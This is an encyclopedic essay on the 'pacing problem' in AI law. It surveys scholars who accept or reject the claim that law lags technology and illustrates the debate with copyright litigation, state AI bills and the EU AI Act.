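# Scholars who reject the claim that law cannot keep pace with AI

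## The claim that law cannot keep pace with technology

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than laws and regulators can respond. Writers on technology policy have made this claim about drones, genetic testing and ride-hailing apps, and, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly about artificial intelligence. Some people conclude from it that legislatures should act quickly, others that they should not intervene. Several legal scholars, a research institute and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reject all or part of the claim.

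### What the defenders say

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, set out the claim in an essay for The Bridge (2018). He names three causes. First, computing gets cheaper and more powerful at an exponential rate (carrying data cost about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 and two cents in 2017), and inventors keep combining its parts in new ways. Second, once the public is used to new tools, it expects better ones and resents any politician who takes them away. Third, American government has grown worse at adapting because it adds new rules without clearing out old ones. He summarises the claim with a line from Larry Downes's 2009 book on the subject, "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

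Thierer's main legal example is the US Justice Department's attempt to break up Microsoft, a case that began in the late 1990s and continued into the 2000s. Thierer says the rival browsers Firefox and Chrome made it moot. But the department settled in November 2001, three years before the first full release of Firefox and almost seven before Chrome, so neither browser can explain why the settlement was weak. The case is still a fair example of how long a contested enforcement action can take.

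Thierer links the pacing problem to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, changing course would be easy, but nobody yet knows what the effects will be. By the time the effects show, people and firms have built habits and businesses around the technology, and changing course has become slow and expensive. Thierer sees this dilemma as nearly the same as the pacing problem, but with the implied remedy of controlling a technology while it is young. Thierer distrusts that remedy, which in its strict form would stop inventors from releasing anything until they had proved it harmless.

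Thierer instead wants "soft law", meaning industry standards, agency guidance, codes of practice and other norms that courts do not enforce directly. The 2018 essay grants that innovation advocates have some reason to see a "pacing benefit" in slow government, but says policymakers should not give up oversight altogether. *Governing Emerging Technology* (Thierer 2022) is more pessimistic about traditional governance of technological change, calling it "difficult and, frankly, unlikely", and describes soft law as the second-best option.

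Kevin Frazier, a law professor, started from the same premise but drew the opposite conclusion. In *We need to address the 'pacing problem'*, an opinion piece published a little over a year after ChatGPT's release, Frazier wrote that electricity took 30 years to reach a tenth of households, the telephone 25 and the internet about five, while ChatGPT seemed to need about five weeks. (The ChatGPT figure is not directly comparable, since opening a web page is much easier than wiring a house.) Frazier argued that faster adoption gives Congress less time to think, while a growing number of lobbyists are ready to defend whatever technology businesses already use. To help regulation catch up, Frazier proposed that each agency have an innovation team, that Congress try out laws with expiry dates, and that AI companies tell Congress in advance what they plan to release.

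Frazier has since reversed that conclusion. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) still describes a "stark pacing problem" but argues for patience: "Time is not of the essence." It also keeps the expiry dates but changes their purpose. The earlier piece proposed them to make Congress bolder about passing laws, whereas the later one wants any law Congress passes to lapse unless someone shows that it works. Frazier kept the premise and reversed the policy in under two years, so the premise does little to determine the policy.

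The Collingridge dilemma helps explain how this happens, because it can support either early action, before a technology becomes entrenched, or delay, until regulators know more about it. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues for delay by comparing it to a real option in finance, which gives a firm the right, but not the duty, to invest later. That right is worth money while the future is uncertain, and a regulator who waits holds something similar. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) also starts from the pacing problem and values open options, but for AI that might transform society it calls for "radical efforts to maximize optionality", which is very different from waiting. Rinehart's analogy is weakest where it assumes that the regulator can still use the option later. If Collingridge was right, regulating becomes harder as people come to depend on the technology, and a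 regulator who waits long enough may no longer be able to act.

### Three claims in one

The pacing problem, as people use it in argument, bundles together three claims that need separate evidence:

- (a) **The speed claim:** lawmakers produce new rules more slowly than companies produce new products.
- (b) **The coverage claim:** existing rules do not reach new technology.
- (c) **The restraint claim:** government should therefore hold back, or leave the matter to industry.

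A copyright case shows that the speed claim can hold where the coverage and restraint claims fail. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company Anthropic over the books it had used to build its models. The US Copyright Act dates from 1976, and the courts have still not settled whether training a model on protected works is lawful, so the speed claim holds on that question. But Wilf-Townsend (2026) recounts in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that Judge William Alsup ruled against the company on the narrower ground of piracy, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. An old rule against pirating books applied to a new industry. The slowness of new law gave the judge no reason to hold back, and if he had, the authors would have gone unpaid. A single case cannot refute the coverage and restraint claims for all of AI, but it shows that neither follows from the speed claim.

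Some of the firmest denials of the coverage claim come from people who favour regulatory restraint. Dickinson and Frazier point out that liability for defamation depends on whether someone culpably released a false and damaging statement, and has never depended on whether a human wrote it, so courts can apply defamation law to chatbots. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to discrimination cases and the power to recall products. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) makes the general argument that because law on fraud, injury and contract already exists, however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it". These authors treat the reach of existing law as a reason to add nothing to it, though an enforcement agency could equally treat it as a reason to open more cases.

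Existing rules do sometimes fail. US transport regulations require a long-haul trucker who stops at the roadside to set out warning triangles, but a driverless truck has nobody on board to do this. The JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, takes this example from the journalist Timothy B. Lee. The rule applies to the driverless truck but requires something the truck cannot do. This is a different problem from having no applicable rule, and a legislature would fix it differently.

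The restraint claim also has more than one version. Thierer would rely on soft law, while Dickinson and Frazier would leave most of the work to judges, who are part of government. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* defends soft law but reports that about two-thirds of the programmes its researchers examined had no public mechanism for ensuring that they met their commitments. It argues that waiting for legislation would be worse.

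The case for restraint is also in tension with itself, because much of it complains that law comes too early. Dickinson and Frazier criticise two state bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, for tying duties to the amount of computing power that a developer uses to train a model. Ordinary models soon cross a threshold that legislators meant for the largest few, so the rule covers conduct it should not. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, object that American legislators introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months, almost eight a day, which does not suggest that lawmakers are slow to respond. The complaints that law is too slow and that it comes too early are compatible if the problem is that mistakes are hard to correct. A statute may be quick to pass but very slow to repeal, so a mistake can stay in force after the technology that prompted it is gone.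 This is a better argument than the claim that law is in a race with technology, and it applies far more to rules written for one named technology than to general law.

### Law at four speeds

"Law" covers several institutions that act at different speeds. A legislature can pass a statute within a single session if a majority wants it, or go decades without passing one. An agency rule usually takes years because the agency must publish a draft, answer comments and then defend the rule in court. An agency can start an enforcement action under existing law as soon as it has the evidence, although a company that contests the action can prolong it for years. A court can issue an emergency order within days or weeks, but a final ruling on a new question, with appeals, takes years.

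These speeds affect one another. Dickinson describes rulemaking procedures so burdensome that agencies instead use guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are quicker but make it harder for the public to hold anyone to account. Legislatures also vary widely in speed. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, counted 219 AI bills that US states signed into law in 2025, though it adds that most AI bills either lack substance or apply only to particular sectors. In Congress, by contrast, a safety framework for the most advanced models, the Great American AI Act, was still only a proposal in July 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best such framework yet but harmful on balance as written, because it would override so much state law.

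### The evidence that law is slower

The best current evidence for the claim that law cannot keep pace comes from the courts, the institution that Dickinson and Frazier recommend. Wilf-Townsend reported in May 2026 that plaintiffs had filed 105 copyright suits against AI companies, and that many were held up by disputes over which court should hear them or what each side must disclose. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and by the spring of 2026 the docket had passed 1,300 entries. In the first months of that year, it went from entry 1,082, about output logs, to entry 1,266, about an expert's deposition, while Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

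Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties have since asked Judge Sidney Stein, in a September request, to decide without a trial whether training is "fair use", the exception in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. On 6 November Stein allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs. Almost three years after the *Times* filed its complaint, the central question was still undecided, and the losing side may appeal Stein's ruling.

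Wilf-Townsend argues that the delay also makes a ruling against AI companies less likely. While the cases are pending, companies invest on the assumption that training is lawful. Eventually, a ruling against them would threaten an industry whose four biggest spenders planned 2026 outlays as large as the economy of a mid-sized European country, and few judges would want to issue it. Stein's decision will be one test of this prediction about how judges behave. The argument applies Collingridge's point about entrenchment to courts instead of regulators.

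Legal delay does not always favour AI developers, although the term "pacing benefit" implies that it does. A hospital may decide not to use an AI system if it cannot tell who will be liable for the system's errors. Wilf-Townsend therefore rejects regulatory restraint, while accepting that law moves more slowly than technology. Wilf-Townsend calls for agency rules, clear lines of liability, outside auditors and faster procedure, and notes that judges can already speed up cases. In March 2026, Anthropic needed only a preliminary injunction, a fast form of relief, to block the Defense Department from labelling it a supply chain risk.

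The most detailed measurement on the technology side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data on released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing power and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

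The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica notes that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders, including legislators, therefore cannot check the strongest part of the case. In a second METR study from the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which is a problem for any statute whose duties depend on a measured threshold.

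Taken at face value, a doubling in the pace of technical change means that a rule that takes two years to write now faces as much change as one that took four years did before. This strongly supports the speed claim, at least for rules about what models can do. It is much less relevant to the coverage claim, which depends on how often a better model raises a new legal question. For example, a false statement about a named person raises the same question in defamation law whichever model produced it.

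### Where the critics aim

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, challenges the coverage claim by dividing it into distinct legal problems, though she grants that the image of a race has some truth in it. Joshua Fairfield, an American law professor, challenges the speed claim by arguing that law is itself a kind of technology that people can improve. Frank Pasquale, another American law professor, challenges the restraint claim by asking who gains when people call law too slow. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, also challenges the restraint claim and would put the burden of proof on companies. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, challenged the coverage claim by insisting that existing laws contain no exemption for AI.

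## Lyria Bennett Moses: four kinds of legal problem instead of one race

Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at UNSW Sydney, has written about the supposed race between law and technology for more than twenty years. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), she objected that people who say the law fails to "keep up" seldom define what keeping up would mean, and that most inventions require no change in the law. For example, killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device. Her fullest account is *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), which replaces the idea of a race with four kinds of legal problem.

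The race metaphor assumes that law and technology are each at some measurable stage of progress, so that one can be ahead of the other. Bennett Moses found nothing in the literature to explain why this was apt. Lawyers had used the metaphor for railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet, but most of them specialised in one industry, so few had asked what railway law and computer law have in common. She still writes that, with some care, the metaphor "does contain an important insight", because new technology often causes legal trouble. Some defenders of the pacing problem cite her article in support.

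Bennett Moses traces these legal problems to new conduct. Law limits what people may do, but nobody needs a rule about something technology doesn't yet let them do. The electric can opener saved time but raised no legal question. IVF let infertile couples have a genetically related child, created an industry, and put embryos outside the body, where a divorcing couple could fight over them.

Even then, existing law often settles the matter without controversy. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt he could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no "law of churns". Traffic rules that predate electric windows still apply to cars that have them. A Massachusetts court accepted a typed name at the end of an email as a signature because earlier courts had accepted one on a telegram. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and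 Technological Change?* (2007), Bennett Moses calls the legal problems that technology causes "relatively rare and quite specific". She supports this with examples, not a count, so it is only a plausible judgement about frequency.

### The four problems

Some new conduct needs a special law. Nineteenth-century railways were dangerous to work on, and employers had little reason to make them safer, because courts held that workers accepted the risks of the job. In 1842, the chief justice of Massachusetts reasoned that everyone would be safest if the workers bore the cost of accidents. Power brakes and automatic couplers later gave the railways most of the control over safety, but of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893, Congress required safety equipment and barred railways without it from arguing that workers had accepted the risk.

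Other problems involve uncertainty. Before IVF, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Once doctors could place one woman's embryo in another woman's womb, a rule giving custody to the "mother" might mean either of them. Bennett Moses distinguishes this from ordinary vagueness. A legislator who bans vehicles from a park can foresee arguments about bicycles and roller skates and settle them with a definition, but no legislator in 1800 could have foreseen the need to define "mother". She takes the point from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that no wording can rule out every future doubt, because the world may change in ways nobody imagined.

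A rule may also be clear but fit its purpose badly. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers whose impairment "substantially limits" a major life activity, but a genetic test can reveal a disease years before it limits anything. In 1995, the agency that enforces the Act said the Act covered workers whose employers discriminated against them because of such a test. Four years later, the Supreme Court seemed to reject that view, because "limits" is in the present tense. A worker therefore had a remedy if an employer wrongly believed that the gene was already disabling, but probably none if the employer was worried about future illness. The Act was under-inclusive because it missed conduct that many people think its purpose should cover. AI agents may have exposed a similar gap in the US hacking statute. The rule requiring a driverless truck to put out warning triangles, by contrast,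 is over-inclusive.

Finally, a rule can become obsolete because the reason for it has gone. Before the Radio Act of 1927, stations drowned each other out, and the only technical solution was to give each one its own frequency. Since the 1940s, engineers have known ways for several transmitters to share a frequency. This weakens the main argument for exclusive licences, and regulators have opened part of the spectrum to shared use. Exclusive rights may still be better for other reasons.

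These problems need different solutions, but the coverage claim treats them as a single gap. A court can decide what "mother" means, but it cannot write a railway safety code, and repealing an obsolete rule does not help a worker whom another rule leaves out.

### Why better drafting is not enough

Many people hope to prevent such problems by drafting technology-neutral laws, which don't name a technology so that they will fit later technologies too. Bennett Moses found more than four hundred articles that mention such laws, but few of the articles explain how to write one. She tests the idea on a rule about car brakes.

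A statute that requires anti-lock brakes favours one device over any other that stops a car equally well. A better draft requires every car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. This treats all existing brakes fairly, but it would still exclude an imaginary car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The drafter can instead prohibit harmful collisions, then keep making the rule more general until it reads "All must act so as to preserve human life". That rule would treat every future invention alike, but it wouldn't lead any car maker to design a safer car.

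A rule that can survive more inventions usually gives less guidance, though some rules, such as limits on market power, work well even in very general terms. Bennett Moses advises legislators to write at the most general level at which the law still has practical effect, and to define words such as "document" by what they are meant to cover. Even good drafting could not have made the Radio Act of 1927 both technologically neutral and effective, because assigning separate frequencies was the only known way to prevent interference. Congress made the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 too specific. It wanted to compensate copyright owners for digital copying but wrote the statute around digital tape, and most copying then moved to the internet.

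Dickinson agrees that legislators cannot future-proof a statute, since they forecast technology badly, and concludes that they should hold back. Bennett Moses concludes instead that other institutions must be able to repair statutes, since every statute will become outdated. Legislatures should set a broad goal, such as safe vehicles, and let an expert agency write the detailed rules, because an agency can usually amend a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Judges should read rules in light of their purpose. American courts did this in the 1960s when they admitted computer printouts as evidence, although the rule on business records assumed paper originals. She would not let judges set aside obsolete statutes, as the legal scholar Guido Calabresi had proposed, because obsolescence causes too few of the legal problems that new technology creates to justify so much judicial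 power.

Bennett Moses wrote a checklist for law reform bodies, which would look for whatever the agencies and courts miss. The reviewer lists what a technology newly allows people to do and asks whether any of it should be banned or limited. The reviewer then asks whether each existing rule applies, whether its purpose suggests that it should, and whether it rests on facts that are no longer true. She admits that a rigorous review "might take a professional life-time", but even a partial one can expose people who use a new technology as an excuse to attack a rule they already disliked.

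Her advice about agencies is the most out of date. She relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so an agency could resolve many uncertainties without waiting for a court. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency power to write detailed rules, but a company that challenges the agency's reading of a statute in court now has a better chance of winning.

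### Technology as the wrong target

In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), Bennett Moses turned from whether law can keep pace with technology to what regulators should target. Her UNSW profile lists "the problems of treating 'technology' as an object of regulation" among her research interests. Her 2007 work already contains reasons for this objection. "Technology" may mean tools, factories, applied science or any efficient method. Even if it means only tools, the birth control pill and nuclear power raise very different legal questions, though both let people do something new.

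She asks instead how law should adjust to "sociotechnical change", meaning change in tools together with change in what people do with them. If there is no single thing called technology to regulate, there is nothing for law to catch up with, and the task is to check whether particular rules still suit what people do. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, similarly argues that the social use of a technology is what upsets the balance a law was meant to strike. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) applies the idea to AI, arguing that regulators who take AI applications or legal fields one by one also need to ask how, when and why AI changes what people do.

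A law that targets a particular technology can still be sensible. The 1893 railway law required physical equipment, and an inspector can check a brake more easily than a company's general care for its workers. The computing-power thresholds in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act have the same advantage, even if they soon go out of date.

### Who is the author of a computer-generated work?

In 2007, Bennett Moses observed that computer-generated works made the word "author" ambiguous, much as IVF had done with "mother". The author might be the person who wrote the program, the person who ran it or the program itself. US courts have since had to consider the question, and the dispute involves all four of her kinds of legal problem.

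On 19 May 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 March 2025.

The uncertainty arose because the Copyright Act of 1976 never defines "author". Judge Patricia Millett explained in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the rest of the Act assumes a human being. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, the author's family can inherit certain rights, and an owner must sign to transfer a copyright. No single provision is decisive. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, counted as authors even when they could not own copyrights. But together the provisions made human authorship the best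 reading. Millett added that the Copyright Office had adopted the same rule in 1973, and inferred that Congress accepted it when it used the word "author" in the 1976 Act.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. The Court can still take up human authorship in a later case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

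Whether the rule fits its purpose is a separate question. Copyright exists to encourage people to create, and a machine needs no encouragement, but a person who directs one might. Thaler argued that he was the author because he made and used the machine, but he did so too late for the court to consider it. Jason Allen's case directly raises the question of whether a person who directs a machine can be the author. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, Allen applied in September 2022 to register a prize-winning picture made with the image generator Midjourney, and sued two years later after the Copyright Office refused. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Copyrighting AI and Art*, expects the case to produce the first court ruling on how much human direction is enough. The court had still not ruled when Romano Law described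 the dispute in *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), nearly four years after Allen applied.

The rule may also be losing part of its justification. In 1978, a commission Congress set up to study new technology saw "no reasonable basis for considering that a computer in any way contributes authorship". The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggests that this may no longer be accurate. If so, the rule will need other grounds, such as the purpose of encouraging people.

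Congress could also write a special law for machine-made works. The British Parliament did so in 1988, providing that whoever makes the arrangements necessary for the work is its author. LexBlog reports that the American appeals court left that policy choice to Congress.

How long the law took to answer depends on when one starts counting. Thaler waited almost six years for the appeals court and almost seven for the case to end. But the Copyright Office had raised the question of machine authorship in a 1966 report to Congress and answered it in 1973, 46 years before Thaler applied, so the courts confirmed a rule that applicants could already look up. The law is late on the question in Allen's case, which matters to far more people because most users of an image generator give it some direction. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the 2025 ruling but predicts that the practical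 effect of requiring a human author "will be thin".

### Fairfield's stronger claim

Joshua Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology* (2021), concedes much less to the race metaphor than Bennett Moses does and says that "Law can keep up". Fairfield argues that law is itself a "social technology", which people make out of language, as they make companies, nations and money, and can improve as they improve other tools. Bennett Moses had considered this broad sense of "technology" in 2007 and set it aside because a new way of regulating is already a change in the law, so asking how it affects the law would be circular. She asks how new physical capabilities affect existing rules, while Fairfield asks whether people can get better at making rules.

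Fairfield argues that much of the law's slowness is deliberate. Lawyers and judges often wait years for a technology to mature because they think acting early would be a mistake. Fairfield also sees the failure to regulate as a particularly American problem, since many other countries regulate the same technologies. Fairfield calls the claim that law cannot keep up "propaganda" from companies that want to avoid legal responsibility, and argues that law is often far ahead of technology, a point the Copyright Office's 1973 rule supports.

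But Fairfield is describing what law could do if people rebuilt it. Fairfield warns that society and its tools will drift further apart unless reform begins now, and calls the weakness of legal limits on government surveillance "a fundamental failure of law". The speed claim is about what legislatures, agencies and courts do now, so it could be true even if Fairfield is right. Fairfield also tells readers to watch how fast law is accelerating instead of what it currently says. By that standard, law on AI has a great deal to do, given the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic.

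### Solvable, but how soon?

Bennett Moses's classification shows that the problems vary and that institutions can often solve them, but not that they solve them in time. In her own examples, people lived with the faulty rule for between 13 and about 50 years before legislators fixed it. George Westinghouse patented the railway air brake in 1869, 24 years before Congress passed the safety law. American courts began to hear blood-test evidence in paternity suits in the 1930s, but until 1980 California law conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent. Congress closed the gap in disability law with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, 13 years after the enforcement agency had tried to close it by interpretation.

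Whom such a delay hurts depends on what the law allows in the meantime. Bennett Moses notes that where no rule exists, a practice is permitted by default. Crootof and Ard (2021), who build on her work in *Structuring Techlaw*, make the choice of default a separate step in their method. If the law permits a new practice until someone acts, the people it harms must organise to get a rule, whereas if the law restricts the practice, the people who profit from it must organise to lift the restriction. The size and political power of each group then affect whether anyone corrects an early mistake. In Allen's case the default is refusal, so the delay hurts Allen. In the copyright suits over AI training, companies carry on in the meantime, so the delay hurts the authors.

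## Frank Pasquale and AI Now: who gains when law is said to be too slow

Legal delay helps whoever is free to act in the meantime, so a company that profits from a new technology has a reason to present the delay as inevitable. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an extract from his 2020 book, Pasquale complains that politicians "have tended toward fatalism, routinely lamenting that regulators and courts cannot keep up". He is equally critical of technologists who want to replace people in work that machines still do badly. He calls both attitudes "premature", because the future of automation depends on millions of small decisions that people have yet to make.

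Pasquale proposes four laws to guide those decisions. They are addressed to the people who build robots, unlike the three laws that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov addressed to robots themselves in 1942. Under Pasquale's laws, AI should complement professionals instead of replacing them. It should not counterfeit humanity or intensify zero-sum arms races, and it must always identify its creator, controller and owner. In an interview for the magazine *Commonweal*, Lawrence Joseph asked Pasquale whether such laws would do too much to shape the technology. Pasquale conceded the point, saying "I definitely have an industrial policy".

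### Rules that set the pace of automation

Pasquale argues that professional codes, insurance policies and statutes already influence the "scope and pace of robotization". For example, they could affect whether a company builds a robot that replaces a hospital nurse or software that warns the nurse about a dangerous combination of drugs.

Licensing law may reserve certain tasks for qualified nurses. The robot then has no legal market until the state changes the law, while the software can go on sale at once. Tort law determines who pays for mistakes. If courts hold a hospital liable whenever a robot acts alone and injures someone, but judge a nurse who uses software by the ordinary professional standard, the hospital has a reason to buy the software. Courts could also speed up automation by finding a hospital negligent for not using a tool that most others use. The seller may ask the hospital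 to accept all liability for errors, and if courts enforce that contract term, the seller can release a less tested product sooner. Public and private insurers decide what care they will pay for, and a hospital that gets paid for a nurse's visit but not for a robot's will probably keep the nurse.

Pasquale also has a political reason to prefer software that helps nurses over robot nurses. Only a few firms have the data and money to build a robot nurse, so those firms would gain a lot of influence over medicine. Many more developers can make the software.

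On this view, the law already partly determines how fast technology moves, and a legislature that does nothing keeps the current pace. The argument is strongest in fields like medicine, where somebody has to license a product or pay for it. It is weaker for a chatbot, which can answer a medical question at home without involving a hospital, licensing board or insurer. It also doesn't follow that the current pace is good, since nobody wrote the payment or liability rules with AI in mind.

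In *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, a review of the book, Squitieri objects that Pasquale barely explains who would enforce the four laws and, when he does, relies too heavily on federal regulators. In the United States, the states license most professions. A federal official might decide that coal mining in West Virginia is too dangerous or degrading for people, while local officials know miners who find it fulfilling. Squitieri would let the states try different rules and compare the results before adopting any national one. A long wait for national law would then be partly a way to learn which rules work.

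Part of the reply is in passages that Squitieri cites. Pasquale wants dedicated regulators because legislators cannot foresee every situation, but he would also let local bodies develop their own standards. He opposes "sweeping preemption", meaning laws that would stop courts from assigning blame for negligence. Most American tort law is state law, so state courts could do much of the regulating without a new federal agency. Squitieri accepts that his own proposals are compatible with Pasquale's thesis. Products such as driverless cars are a harder case because their makers want the same software to work everywhere. Squitieri expects local speed limits to disappear once Washington treats speed limits as a federal matter.

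### "A regulated space"

AI Now attacks the industry more directly. Kak and Myers West had recently advised the FTC when they wrote *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), a little over four months after ChatGPT's release. They say policymakers do not have to start from scratch, because AI and the companies that make it "already exist in a regulated space", and their examples include intellectual property, anti-discrimination and cybersecurity law. In a remark that the AI Now Institute reproduces, Myers West has also described starting with "the existing laws on the books" as the more straightforward path.

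Their best example of speed comes from Italy, where the privacy regulator banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its release, under data protection law that predated the chatbot. The regulator lifted the ban about four weeks later, once OpenAI had made changes, so the old law affected a new product while the public was still discovering it.

Kak and Myers West also want new tools, including limits on data collection, stronger antitrust law and bans on some uses, such as software that claims to read workers' emotions. They argue that talk of building AI law from nothing "works mostly to industry's best interests", because it slows enforcement and updates to the law. They dispute the coverage claim but largely accept the speed claim, since they call for urgent scrutiny of large models "given the frenzied speed of rollout to the public".

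They also reject the idea that regulation chills progress. They want the law to "introduce friction and shape the direction of innovation", and they deny that every new AI product counts as progress. Their example is facial recognition, which seemed unstoppable in 2018 until local campaigns persuaded several cities to ban official use of it. But they report that the technology has since spread to cars and virtual reality, so the bans changed its course but did not stop it. They do not estimate how many useful products regulation prevents, so a critic such as Thierer, who thinks that number is large, could accept everything they say about power and still disagree with them.

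### The race with China and the fight over general-purpose models

In their chapter on the United States and China, Kak and Myers West discuss a race between countries and say little about whether law can keep pace with technology. Their clearest statement about speed is that talk of an AI race has "served to push back against calls for slower, more intentional development" and against stronger legal protections. They add that warnings of American decline are meant to create urgency.

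Much of their evidence concerns antitrust and privacy. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former security officials warned that new antitrust bills would help China, and *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce later made a similar argument against a federal privacy bill. Kak and Myers West reply that China has fined its own large technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, and has passed data protection laws. This undermines the picture of China as a country without regulation, but it does not settle whether a particular American rule would help a Chinese competitor.

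Their other main example is the EU's AI Act. General-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks, fitted badly into a law that sorted AI systems by their intended use. According to Kak and Myers West, an early text would have exempted developers of such models and placed duties only on whoever adapted one for a high-risk use. In September 2022, ten industry associations opposed any legal liability for the original developers, saying it would harm open-source software. An unofficial American position paper, leaked the next month, described duties on developers as "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible to meet.

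Kak and Myers West argue that both the developers of AI models and the companies that use them should have duties. Developers choose the training data and design, which cause many of the later problems, and they profit from licensing their models. A company that buys access to a model cannot fix the data behind it. Kak and Myers West also cite Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who argued that even a well-designed general model cannot guarantee safety in every use, so the law should concentrate on particular applications.

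The industry lost this argument, and the final Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The episode gives some support to the claim that law is too slow, because the Commission published its draft in April 2021 and ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating. But legislators were able to repair the text before it became law. The associations' argument was about open source and unknown future uses, and did not depend on the law being slow.

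### Making the product wait for the law

AI Now's most important proposal for the pacing problem is to put the burden of proof on companies. Kak and Myers West want firms "to demonstrate that they are not doing harm", as drug makers must before they sell a drug. This would reverse the default that Crootof and Ard describe, under which a new practice goes ahead until someone stops it. At present, journalists, researchers and regulators usually have to find evidence of harm before the law responds.

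If the company had to prove its case first, it could not sell the product until the regulator approved it. A slow regulator would cost the company sales and deprive its customers of a product that might help them. The company would also have a reason to help speed up the regulator's decisions, as drug companies did in the United States. After years of complaints that slow reviews kept useful drugs from patients, Congress in 1992 let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees, and the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews in return. The companies were willing to pay for quicker decisions because they could not sell a drug until the agency approved it.

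It is harder to say what an AI company should prove. A drug company tests a fixed substance against a named disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use and its developer may change it every few months. Kak and Myers West sometimes ask firms to show that they do no harm and sometimes only that they comply with the law. Compliance is much easier to show, but only if the law is clear about what it requires. A costly approval process could also strengthen the large companies whose power AI Now wants to reduce, since small firms are less able to afford the wait.

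### Jasanoff and "law lag"

The suspicion that talk of slow law protects innovators predates the current debate about AI and has roots in science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. OpenUM's *The Social Costs of Innovation*, a lecture summary, describes lawyers who "appease innovators" by treating any conflict as mere "law lag" that they will soon fix. This keeps them from asking whether the new technology is desirable. The abstract for the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* says that the usual picture of law as a follower of science "profoundly misrepresents" their relationship.

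Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard professor, makes a more careful argument, which accepts that law is often late. Joyner (2016), reviewing her book *The Ethics of Invention* under the same title, reports her view that legal protections usually lag behind new technology. In *Governing innovation* (2009), Jasanoff writes that regulation "comes into play only after important design choices are already in place". She traces law's lateness to a political bargain that Vannevar Bush, the US government's wartime science adviser, set out in 1945. Under that bargain, the state would pay for research, scientists would govern themselves, and regulators would step in late, shortly before a product reached the market.

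They could have chosen otherwise. Before the 2008 financial crisis, India's central bank governor, Y.V. Reddy, held banks to strict standards and kept them away from the new debt products that later ruined banks elsewhere. The Indian banks earned less at first, but by the end of 2008 one banker who had criticised Reddy was saying that he had saved them.

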